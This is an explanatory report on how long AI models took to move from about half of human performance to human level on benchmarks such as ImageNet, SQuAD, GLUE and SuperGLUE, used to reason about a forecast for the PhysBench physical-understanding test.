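# How long AI benchmarks take to go from half of human performance to human level, and what that implies for PhysBench

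## How the distance to human level is measured

PhysBench tests how well AI models understand the physical world from images and video. Its questions include which object a rolling cart will hit first and how a light source has moved between two pictures. The main table of *PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares 39 models with a group of people. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 49.49% of the questions correctly, about half the human average of 95.87%. To forecast when models will match people on this test, we can look at how long models took to go from half the human score to human level on earlier tests.

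### Benchmarks, baselines and reference classes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so results from different models and years can be compared. The number this rule produces is the metric. On PhysBench the metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Other benchmarks count errors or give partial credit for nearly correct answers.

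A score of 49.49% means little alone, since it could come from a weak model or a very hard test. Researchers therefore compare it with the human baseline, which is the score measured or estimated for a stated group of people on the same benchmark and metric.

One way to forecast how long models will take to reach human level on PhysBench is to look at how long they took on similar benchmarks. These past cases are called the reference class, and how often or how fast an outcome occurred among them is the base rate. One could instead study PhysBench itself, asking which abilities the models lack, what training data would supply them, and how soon a laboratory might collect it. Forecasts made this way tend to leave out delays and surprises that nobody thought of.

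It is hard to decide which benchmarks are similar enough to PhysBench to compare with it. *HellaSwag* (2019) introduced a language test on which people scored above 95% and the best models below 48%, nearly the same scores as on PhysBench. But HellaSwag involves choosing a sensible continuation for a written description, while PhysBench requires a model to see. A forecaster who counts only visual tests of physical understanding will have very few cases. Including all benchmarks gives a larger sample, but models may have reached human level on some of them for reasons that do not apply to PhysBench.

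### Half of the human score, or a third of the way

The simplest measure of the starting position is the start ratio:

start ratio = best AI score at the starting date ÷ human baseline

For PhysBench this is 49.49 ÷ 95.87 = 0.516, or 51.6%.

This figure flatters the model. Every PhysBench question has four options with one correct answer, so a program that picks at random will score about 25%, and the start ratio credits that program with 26.1% of the human level. The chance-corrected ratio removes the free points from both sides:

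chance-corrected ratio = (AI score − guessing score) ÷ (human baseline − guessing score)

GPT-4o scored 49.49% on PhysBench, about half the human average of 95.87%. Guessing would give 25%, so GPT-4o had covered (49.49 − 25) ÷ (95.87 − 25) = 24.49 ÷ 70.87 = 34.6% of the distance from guessing to the human average.

The two ratios differ more as a score approaches the guessing level. On the PhysBench questions about scenes (such as light, viewpoint and temperature), GPT-4o scored 30.15% and humans scored 94.91%, which gives a start ratio of 31.8% but a chance-corrected ratio of 7.4%. On a yes/no test with a human baseline of 95%, random guessing would give a start ratio of 52.6%. The difference mostly disappears on tests without answer options, because random answers score almost nothing. *QuantiPhy*, for instance, requires models to give a number for the size, velocity or acceleration of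 an object in a video.

Chance correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks evenly among all the options, but a model may do better by ruling some out. A model that always eliminated two wrong options on PhysBench and guessed between the other two would average 50%, almost exactly GPT-4o's score. A model can also score below chance. Chat-UniVi-13B, a video model, scored 10.36%, and Chow and colleagues note that many video models described the clip instead of naming an option. So the corrected figure of 34.6% is a better guide to the distance than the uncorrected 51.6%, but it is not the share of questions that GPT-4o understood.

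Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses another scale for twelve well-known benchmarks, with human performance at 0 and the first AI score on each benchmark at −100. This scale works well for charting progress but badly for choosing a reference class, because a benchmark that began at 10% of the human level and one that began at 90% both start from −100. If GPT-4o's score were the starting point for PhysBench, a model would reach −50 with an accuracy of 72.68%, which is already 76% of the human baseline.

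From here on, "52%" for PhysBench means GPT-4o's score as a share of the human baseline, which is the start ratio of 51.6% given above, rounded. It could be confused with the raw score of 51.94% that Chow and colleagues recorded for the model InternVL2.5-38B in a further round of tests in December 2024. That raw score corresponds to a start ratio of 54.2% and a chance-corrected ratio of 38.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored higher in the same round, at 55.11%.

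### Whose score counts as human

Both formulas divide by a figure that depends on the human baseline, which depends on whom the researchers tested and how they combined the answers. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, describes several ways to set the baseline. Some researchers average the scores of a few judges, often crowd workers paid to do small online tasks. Others take the judges' majority vote, as in *SWAG* (2018), a test of predicting what happens next in a scene. Some use the rate at which annotators agree. Others add an "expert" score as a ceiling, typically by testing people who helped create the dataset.

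The choice between an average and a vote can matter a lot. Suppose five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80%, but if researchers count the group as correct whenever at least three of the five are, the group scores 94%. A model that scores 45% is then at 56% of the human level by the average and 48% by the vote. People tend to miss the same hard questions, so the actual gain from voting is usually smaller, but a vote still compares one model with a group of people.

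The choice of people who take the test matters at least as much. *PHYBench*, a set of written physics problems that is easily confused with PhysBench, has a baseline from 81 physics students at Peking University, who each had three hours for eight problems. They averaged 61.9%, and the top quartile reached 71.4%. The *PHYBench* abstract calls these students "human experts" and reports that the best model in the original evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.9%. The model's start ratio is therefore 59.6% against the average student and 51.7% against the top quartile. If the organisers had tested adults with no training in physics, the human average might well have been below 36.9%, and the same model would have counted as above human level from the start.

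The human baseline also depends on the metric. The same students average 61.9 on PHYBench for accuracy but 70.4 on its partial-credit score, which rewards a formula for being close to the right one. Comparing a model's partial-credit score with the students' accuracy would make the model look better than it is.

For PhysBench's human baseline, Chow and colleagues paid 12 graduate students in science and engineering to answer its questions, after screening them with qualifying questions about basic physical concepts. Each student received every question, over ten online sessions with no time limit. The baseline of 95.87% is the average of their individual scores, not the score of a committee. Because the students were educated and screened, it does not describe the general public.

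Testing a different group of people could have raised the start ratio more than it could have lowered it. Even a perfect human score would only have lowered the ratio from 51.6% to 49.5%. If hurried crowd workers had averaged 85%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ratio would have been 58.2%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers should report their evaluations, covers most of these points. It requires a report to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the test conditions and the resources participants had. The report must also justify using a human summary figure that is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's. The description of the PhysBench baseline gives the number of people, their background, the screening and the time conditions, which is enough to show what a model would have matched by reaching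 95.87%.

Even when the human baseline is well documented, a model that reaches it has only matched a score obtained under certain conditions, which does not show that it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines claims that language models had overtaken people, and finds faults, often favouring the systems, in the test data, the measures and the human comparisons. It concludes that the evidence did not establish whether models or people were better. This limitation is tolerable for a forecast about scores.

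### Wrong answers in the answer key

Benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous reference answers, called label noise, which limit the score that even a perfect solver can get. If the answer key for a 100-question test is wrong on four questions, a solver who answers every question correctly scores 96. If people average 94 on this test, a model can beat them by at most two points through correct answers alone. A model that scores above 96 must have reproduced some of the key's errors, perhaps because it learned the habits of the people who wrote the key.

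Ambiguity often enters while researchers are building the test. For SWAG, crowd workers saw the start of a scene with six possible endings, one real and five machine-generated, and picked the best and second best. They placed the real ending in one of those two positions 73.7% of the time. In the other quarter of cases, they preferred at least two invented endings, as can be expected when more than one thing could plausibly happen next. The researchers used these rankings to filter the questions. After about 1,000 examples, they judged agreement high enough to use one worker for each of the remaining 112,000, with periodic checks, so most of the answer key depended on a single person's judgment of what was likely in each scene.

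Label noise in PhysBench looks small. Chow and colleagues drew 500 questions at random, collected explanations from three models, and had experts sort the models' mistakes by cause. Dataset errors accounted for about 1% of the mistakes. Since GPT-4o got roughly half of the questions wrong, that comes to about 0.5% of all questions, though the experts could only count the faults they noticed. The human average of 95.87% gives a looser upper limit. Any question whose official answer all 12 participants rejected would count fully against that average, so such questions can make up at most 4.13% of the test. Label noise is therefore not a reason to think that models can't reach 95.87%.

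A noisier benchmark may saturate early. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen before any model reaches the human baseline if that baseline is very high, or long afterwards if the people who set the baseline found the test difficult.

### The rule for counting time

The same thresholds apply to every benchmark in the comparison. The right-hand column shows what they amount to on PhysBench.

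| Term | Rule | On PhysBench |
|---|---|---|
| Half-way band | Best AI score between 40% and 60% of the human baseline | 38.35% to 57.52% |
| Near-human level | At least 95% of the human baseline | 91.08% or more |
| Crossing | First published AI score at or above the human baseline | 95.87% or more |
| Crossing time | Months from the first dated score in the band to the crossing, or from the benchmark's release if it came out in the band | Counted from a start in the band |

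The band uses the start ratio rather than the chance-corrected ratio because the start ratio needs only two published numbers and works for tests without answer options. The chance-corrected ratio is still useful as a second measure, especially for tests with few options. Error rates need converting to accuracy first, so an error rate of 26% becomes an accuracy of 74%.

Some cases fall near the edge of the band. The PHYBench human average has a margin of 2.1 points either way, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's start ratio could be anywhere from 57.7% to 61.7%. Such a case belongs in the class because its central figure falls within the band, but a forecast should not depend on it.

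A model at the near-human threshold on PhysBench would still have to cut its errors by more than half to reach the crossing. It would get 8.92% of the questions wrong, while the human participants got 4.13% wrong.

The starting date is the date of publication, not the date the model was tested. Chow and colleagues tested GPT-4o around mid-August 2024 and published their paper in January 2025, so the choice can shift a crossing time by several months. Scores also cover different sets of questions. The *PhysBench* project page gives results on 8,099 questions for models limited to single images or to video, and on all 10,002 for more general models. Any comparison between a score on the smaller set and the human figure should note this difference.

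On some benchmarks, the first published model already scored above the band. If it had 75% of the human score, for example, the months until a model reached human level cover only the last part of the rise from half of human performance. These cases are worth reporting as evidence about that last part, but averaging them with the others would understate the time the full rise took.

Other benchmarks entered the band and have no recorded crossing. These are censored cases, for which only a minimum is known. Two invented benchmarks show the difference:

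- Benchmark A entered the band in January 2020 and crossed in January 2022, so its crossing time is 24 months.
- Benchmark B entered the band in January 2024 and had not crossed by October 2026, so its crossing time is more than 33 months.

Leaving B out would give an average of 24 months, based only on A, which has reached human level. Treating B as if it had reached human level in October 2026 would give 28.5 months, which is still too low because B has not reached it yet. It is sounder to keep B in the class as "more than 33 months" and combine it with A using survival estimates, statistical methods developed for incomplete waiting times.

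## ImageNet: image classification, 2010 to 2015

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ran on part of it from 2010. The best program in the first contest already had about three quarters of the human score, so ImageNet cannot show how long programs took to go from half of human performance to human level. It does show how long the last quarter took, and how much that time depends on what one counts.

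### Five guesses at a thousand categories

For each photograph, a program had to name the object shown, choosing from 1,000 categories such as "cowboy boot" or "restaurant". Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, then submitted answers for at least 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept back.

Each image carries a single label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program cannot determine which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses and accepted the answer if any of them matched the label. Top-5 error is the percentage of images for which none of the five guesses matches, and top-5 accuracy is 100% minus that figure. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which counts only the first guess. It ranked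 the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used top-5 alone.

The table lists the contest winners that used only the supplied training images, and the first result to beat the human baseline of 5.1% error.

| Year | Entry | Top-5 error | Top-5 accuracy | Accuracy ÷ human accuracy | Human error ÷ AI error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 71.8% | 75.7% | 18.1% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 19.8% |
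| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 83.6% | 88.1% | 31.1% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 43.6% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 76.1% |
| February 2015 | PReLU-nets (Microsoft) | 4.94% | 95.06% | 100.2% | 103.2% |

The organisers replaced 321 of the categories in 2011 and swapped 90 more for breeds of dog in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable because the size of the task stayed the same.

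The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Hand-designed rules turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its local patterns, and a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, learned to use those numbers to tell the categories apart. Xerox won in 2011 with very long, compressed lists, improving on the 2010 result by 2.4 points.

AlexNet, which entered under the team name SuperVision, dropped the hand-designed stage. It was a convolutional neural network, a program that passes an image through many layers of small filters and learns those filters from the raw pixels. It had 60 million adjustable parameters. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. A version trained with extra images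 had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for that year's runner-up, which still used the older methods.

Almost everyone then switched to convolutional networks. In 2013 Clarifai designed several large ones using a technique for visualising what the layers respond to, then averaged their answers. In 2014 Google's team added layers that shrink the data between steps, which let them build a deeper and wider network without much more computation.

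He, Zhang and colleagues passed human level outside the contest, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). Units in earlier networks output zero for any negative input, but theirs let negative values through, scaled by a factor that the network learns. This cut the top-5 error of a 14-layer test network from 13.34% to 12.75%. They also derived a better way to set the starting weights, so that signals neither die out nor explode as they pass through many layers. This let them train a 30-layer network on which the older method stalled, though it did worse than the 14-layer one. They therefore made their largest network wider instead of deeper, and its error fell to 5.71%.

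That is still above 5.1%. The 4.94% that beat a single person in February 2015 came from combining six networks. One network got below 5.1% in December 2015, when Microsoft's ResNet reached 4.49% on the validation images, a separate set with public labels.

### One trained annotator and five volunteers

The human baseline comes from an experiment with two people. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the full list of categories, each with 13 example pictures, and asked for up to five choices. The first annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes happened because the annotator overlooked the right category in the list.

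"Human level" on ImageNet therefore means one well-practised person. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the contest paper, writes that people jokingly call him the reference human for ImageNet, and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the job. Failure to tell similar species and breeds apart caused 37% of the first annotator's mistakes, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. The organisers had added 90 dog categories in 2012, which probably made the human baseline easier to beat.

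The 5.1% figure is also imprecise. It was measured on 1,500 images, so it has a margin of about 1.1 points either way, far more than the 0.16 points by which He and colleagues passed it. If the true human error were at the upper end of that range, an earlier result of 5.98% from the Chinese company Baidu would have been the first to reach human level. Combining two people's answers would instead have made the date later. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9%. Counting either person's correct answer is generous, but the result suggests that a human committee would have stayed ahead of the six networks.

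People without practice do much worse. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, had five people try the task informally for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were not a random sample and had no time limit. The 2011 winner, at 74.2%, about matched the lowest of their scores, and AlexNet passed the median a year later.

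AI Impacts concludes that programs took over 14 years to reach the untrained level and another 3 years to reach the trained level. The 14 years begin in 1998 with LeNet, an early convolutional network that predates ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, programs reached the untrained level in two years, from the 2010 contest to AlexNet. The 3 years run from AlexNet to ResNet, and would be ten months shorter if they ended with He and colleagues' earlier paper.

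The winning program in 2010 was already well above the half-way band, with a top-5 accuracy that was 75.7% of the trained annotator's and 88.6% of the volunteers' median. Correcting for chance hardly changes these figures, since five random guesses among 1,000 categories succeed 0.5% of the time. The band runs from 38.0% to 56.9% top-5 accuracy, and five of the eleven teams in 2010 landed in it. After the 2010 contest, the best programs took 50 to 61 months to reach human level, depending on which month one dates the contest from.

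### Counting errors instead of correct answers

Accuracy understates how much programs improved as they approached human level. Between 2013 and February 2015, the best program's error fell by more than half, while its accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 100.2% of human accuracy.

The choice of scale also changes how large a breakthrough looks. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, compares AlexNet's improvement with the rate of progress over the two previous contests. The improvement equaled 3 years of progress in the raw error rate, 4 years in the logarithm of the error and 6 years in its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two scales because going from 50% error to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. All three figures are rough because the earlier rate of progress is based on only two contests.

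The last column of the table is the human error rate divided by the program's. If the half-way band applied to this ratio, ImageNet would enter the band in 2013, at 43.6%, and reach human level 14 to 25 months later. That time shouldn't be carried over to PhysBench, because GPT-4o's ratio there is far below the band and below even the first ImageNet winner's. GPT-4o got 50.51% of the PhysBench questions wrong and the human participants got 4.13% wrong, which gives a ratio of 8.2%.

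It is fairer to compare the benchmarks by how many times the error must halve. On ImageNet, the error fell from 28.2% to 4.94%, halving two and a half times, or once every 20 to 24 months. GPT-4o's error on PhysBench would have to halve 3.6 times to match humans. PhysBench therefore started further from human level than ImageNet did, by error as well as by accuracy.

### What a single guess would show

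The experiment with the two annotators produced only top-5 figures, so there is no human top-1 score from which to compute a start ratio. Top-1 accuracy would be the closer parallel to most later benchmarks, including PhysBench, because they accept one answer per question.

A 30-layer network by Kaiming He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 16.59%, about the same as AlexNet's, and its first guess was right on 61.4% of the images. That is above the half-way band even if people score 100%. The 2010 winner was much weaker on top-5, and its top-1 accuracy, extrapolated from later networks, may have been near 50%. If so, ImageNet would have started inside the band for any human top-1 score above 83%, and the generous top-5 scoring rule may be the only reason it missed the band.

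The end date would change too. In February 2015, the best single network's first guess matched the label on only 78.4% of the validation images. By 2022 the best models had reached 91.0%. Part of the remaining gap came from the labels, since a program whose first guess is the apple in the picture labelled "strawberry" is marked wrong.

### Better labels and a second human test

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an expert check of validation images that an automatic search for errors had passed as sound. The experts found a problem with 16.0% of them. In 9.1% a second label was also valid, and in the other 6.9% the given label was wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues had counted only 5 wrong labels in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%, so the two teams must have applied very different standards. Allowing five guesses per image solves the problem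 for most images with two valid labels, but not for images with a wrong label. If the 2021 count is right, both the annotator and the networks scored some of their points by matching wrong labels.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, repeated the human comparison with one guess per image and a list of all valid labels. They annotated 40,000 images from ImageNet and a newer test set, ImageNetV2, then tested five trained people on all 1,000 categories. Only the latest models from 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 categories of objects, as opposed to living things, people were still 4% ahead of the best model on ImageNet and 10% ahead on ImageNetV2.

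This puts human level five years later than the top-5 rule does, and about ten years after the first contest. But accepting several labels also raises the starting score, so those ten years don't reliably measure the time from the half-way band to human level. ResNet50, a common mid-sized network, scores 76.0% on top-1 and 84.8% when any valid label counts. A similar increase could put the 2010 winner outside the band again.

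Models then moved slightly ahead. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large Google model, made on the images with multiple labels. They threw out 298, or 44%, because the model's answer was acceptable or the label was faulty. With the corrected labels, ViT-3B scored 97.8% on the 1,000 images used for the human test, and a second model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%. The best person from the 2020 experiment scored 97.4%, which is roughly four images fewer than ViT-3B.

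Greedy Soups's lead came entirely from animals and other organisms, where it scored 98.4% and the person scored 95.4%. On objects the person was still slightly ahead, 99.0% to 98.8%. Someone who knew the categories would find about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining mistakes obviously wrong. Kaiming He and colleagues had similarly warned in 2015 that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

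The later work uses a different metric, so the crossing date remains February 2015. But 2020 is more relevant to a forecast about a test with one answer per question, and using it doubles the time models took to reach human level on ImageNet.

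## SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE: reading and language understanding, 2016 to 2021

SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, began inside the half-way band in June 2016. Models reached human level after 19 months on one metric and 27 months on another. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, began at about 80% of the human score, so, like ImageNet, they only show how long the last part of the rise took.

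### Finding the answer in a paragraph

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. A model gets the paragraph and a question, and must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

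SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

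If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model picks "monsoon trough", the exact match score is zero. Precision is 100%, recall is 50% (two words out of four, not counting "the"), and F1 is 67%.

Each test question had answers from at least three crowd workers. To get a human baseline, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second answer to each question against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. They lost points mostly by including or leaving out inessential words, as in the monsoon example, and seldom by disagreeing about the answer.

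The first baseline was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that used clues such as the words a question shares with a sentence. It scored 40.4% on exact match and 51.0% on F1, which gives start ratios of 52.5% and 58.8%. Correcting for chance barely changes these ratios, since random guessing scores only 4.3% on F1.

SQuAD's start was less like PhysBench's than the ratios suggest. GPT-4o was the best of 39 models on PhysBench, while SQuAD's logistic regression was a simple first attempt. By October 2016 a neural network had an F1 of 70.3%, about 77% of the human score on the revised version of the test. If the SQuAD team had started with a network like that, the benchmark would have started above the band.

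### Two crossings eight months apart

The revised version, SQuAD 1.1, has a human baseline of 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1. The table combines scores from Stanford's official leaderboard with earlier published results, including those in *NewsQA* (2016) and *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017).

| Date | Best system | Exact match | F1 |
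|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression (version 1.0) | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| By October 2016 | Match-LSTM | | 70.3% |
| November 2016 | Best published model | | 77.8% |
| July 2017 | Best model | | 84.7% |
| 6 March 2018 | QANet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | 82.7% | 89.0% |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft) | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT (Google) | 87.4% | 93.2% |
| | Human baseline, version 1.1 | 82.3% | 91.2% |

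Accounts of SQuAD usually say that a model first passed the human exact-match score in January 2018, 19 months after release. QANet was above that score on 6 March, so the true date is at most two months later than these accounts say. A model first passed the human F1 score on 26 September 2018, 27 months after release. An earlier version of nlnet had fallen 0.02 points short of it on 9 September.

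The dates differ because people lose many exact matches over harmless differences in wording. Models trained on 87,599 examples could learn where the crowd workers tended to begin and end an answer. Most of these differences have little effect on F1. QANet matched the reference wording exactly more often than people did, but its inexact answers earned an average F1 of 37%, compared with 50% for people's. F1 is the better guide to whether a reader found the right answer, so 27 months is the better crossing time.

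A stricter human baseline would hardly change this. The SQuAD baseline uses one person's answer per question, and Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) say in *Know What You Don't Know* that it is probably too low. Jia and Liang took the majority vote of three people on 1,000 questions and got an F1 of 92.6%. BERT passed that figure nine days after nlnet passed the SQuAD baseline. A lower baseline would matter much more. *NewsQA* reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, measured with a different method, and models had passed that by July 2017, 13 months after SQuAD's release.

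Progress was also uneven. F1 rose by 19 points in the first four months. At that rate, it would have reached human level in early 2017, but it took until September 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues had warned in 2016 that the rest of the gap would be harder to close. The shortfall from a perfect F1 fell from 49.0 to 8.3 points, halving every 10 to 11 months on average, about twice as fast as error fell on ImageNet.

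### Questions without an answer

Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a model can do well by choosing whichever phrase seems most related to the question. SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A model asked for the name of the treaty should decline to answer, but it may give the name of the act instead.

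Crowd workers also answered these questions, and this time the majority vote, over an average of 4.8 answers per question, reached an F1 of 89.5%. The best of the first models scored 66.3%, or 74.1% of the human level. That is above the half-way band, but a program that never answers would score 48.9%, because about half of the test questions have no answer. Measured from that baseline, the model had covered 43% of the distance to the human score.

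On 20 March 2019 a system built on BERT passed human performance on both metrics, with an F1 of 89.47% against 89.45% for people. This took nine months, a third of the time it took systems to pass human F1 on SQuAD 1.1.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing language tasks into one score. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. In one item, a news text reports the death of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, and the model must decide whether the text implies that "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The correct answer is no, because the text doesn't mention an accident, although Reeve did have one.

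The best GLUE baseline in April 2018 scored 70.0. Nangia and Bowman (2019) published the human baseline a year later in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test examples per task. The human score was 87.1, so GLUE's start ratio is 80.4%.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate of human performance conservative. On the grammar task, their crowd workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. On the question-matching task, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1, but it had trained on 364,000 examples and they had seen 20. Vague instructions probably lowered the human scores as well. On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 across the nine tasks and BERT scored 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points, compared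 with 6.6 on all examples.

The best model scored 83.9 on GLUE on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July, so models passed the human score 13 to 15 months after the benchmark's release. The timing may have depended on a single task, WNLI, in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. For a long time no model beat the 65.1% from always giving the most common answer, until researchers found a way to generate extra training data and reached 90.4%. Since GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, that gain alone adds 2.8 points to the overall score, more than twice the 1.3 points by which models passed people.

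Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) built *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE with eight tasks. They kept two difficult GLUE tasks and chose the rest from about 30 proposals, dropping tasks on which BERT already did well or untrained people did badly. In one item, the model must choose whether the cause of "My body cast a shadow over the grass" was "The sun was rising" or "The grass was cut."

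A version of BERT with extra training scored 71.5 on SuperGLUE, and people scored 89.8. The human scores for four tasks came from earlier papers, and the rest came from hired crowd workers. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* criticises this baseline as unreliable because it used majority votes and samples of only 100 test questions. People scored 100% on two tasks, but a perfect score on 100 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

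The table compares the starts and crossings.

| Benchmark | Released | First best score | Human baseline | Start ratio | Crossing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | June 2016 | 40.4 | 77.0, later 82.3 | 52.5% | January 2018 | 19 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 86.8, later 91.2 | 58.8% | September 2018 | 27 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | June 2018 | 66.3 | 89.5 | 74.1% | March 2019 | 9 |
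| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 80.4% | By July 2019 | 13–15 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 79.6% | Around January 2021 | About 20 |

The SuperGLUE date is the least certain. Contextual AI, a company whose researchers helped make a well-known chart of when models passed human scores, writes that GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster. That is slightly too fast for GLUE, where the best model was still three points below the human score after 13 months. The SuperGLUE claim is consistent with models passing the human score in January 2021 only if they came close to it within a year and then took much longer to pass it.

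### What pre-training added

In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, for example by predicting missing words. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for a specific task. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, made this the standard approach to language benchmarks.

The best GLUE system with no pre-training beyond single words and no joint training on several tasks scored 63.7. A model using ELMo, an earlier pre-trained system that represents each word based on its sentence, scored 66.5. OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2. Pre-training therefore accounts for most of the rise from the early systems to human level, though BERT was also larger than its predecessors and used more computing power.

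BERT also needed fewer labelled examples. When Nangia and Bowman limited it to 1,000 examples per task, it scored 70.7, slightly above GLUE's best original baseline, which was trained on the full sets of up to 393,000 examples. But BERT learned less from a few examples than people did. It scored about 87% on an inference task with 393,000 training examples and 70.1% on a similar one with 2,500, while people scored above 90% on both.

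The effect on SQuAD 2.0 was just as large. The nlnet system had an F1 of 77.1% in September 2018, and BERT had 83.1% in November. BERT with additions passed human performance the following March. On SQuAD 1.1, BERT arrived nine days after F1 had passed human level, so it can't have caused that. ELMo had helped earlier models on that test, raising one from 81.0% to 85.8%.

SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE are therefore not independent cases for forecasting. Models passed human performance on both within about four months of each other, using the same new method. Both benchmarks had also appeared only months before BERT, which shortened their crossing times, whereas SQuAD 1.1 had been open for more than two years by then.

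### Human scores without human reading

To test whether SQuAD models understood the paragraphs, Jia and Liang added one misleading sentence to each. In one example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. The added sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A model that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

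To make such sentences, a program replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. Up to five sentences remained for each question, and the researchers used the one that lowered the model's score the most.

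In the harsher test, which took the worst of several attempts, the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because this scoring also picks up ordinary slips. The best model fell from 88% of the human level to 59%, back inside the half-way band. In the milder test, which added one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2% and the models averaged 46.6%.

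These models predate the systems that passed human level in 2018, so the experiment does not show that those systems had the same weakness. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also note that models trained on similar misleading sentences are no longer easily fooled. They designed SQuAD 2.0 to stay difficult even for models trained on it, but models still passed human level within a year. Once a benchmark measured this weakness, researchers could train models to overcome it.

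Inference tasks, where a model predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, allow other shortcuts. The *GLUE* paper cites several studies showing that data written by crowd workers contains accidental clues to the right label. Some classifiers could exploit these clues when given only the second sentence of each pair. Models also tend to predict that the second sentence follows if its words appear in order inside the first. For example, "The nurse behind the pilot sneezed" contains "the pilot sneezed" but does not imply it.

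For this reason GLUE includes a separate diagnostic set, which does not count towards the main score. Experts wrote pairs of sentences that differ by only a few words, such as "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence implies the first, but not vice versa. Classifiers that saw only one sentence of each pair scored 32.7% and 36.4% on this set, about what guessing among three labels would give.

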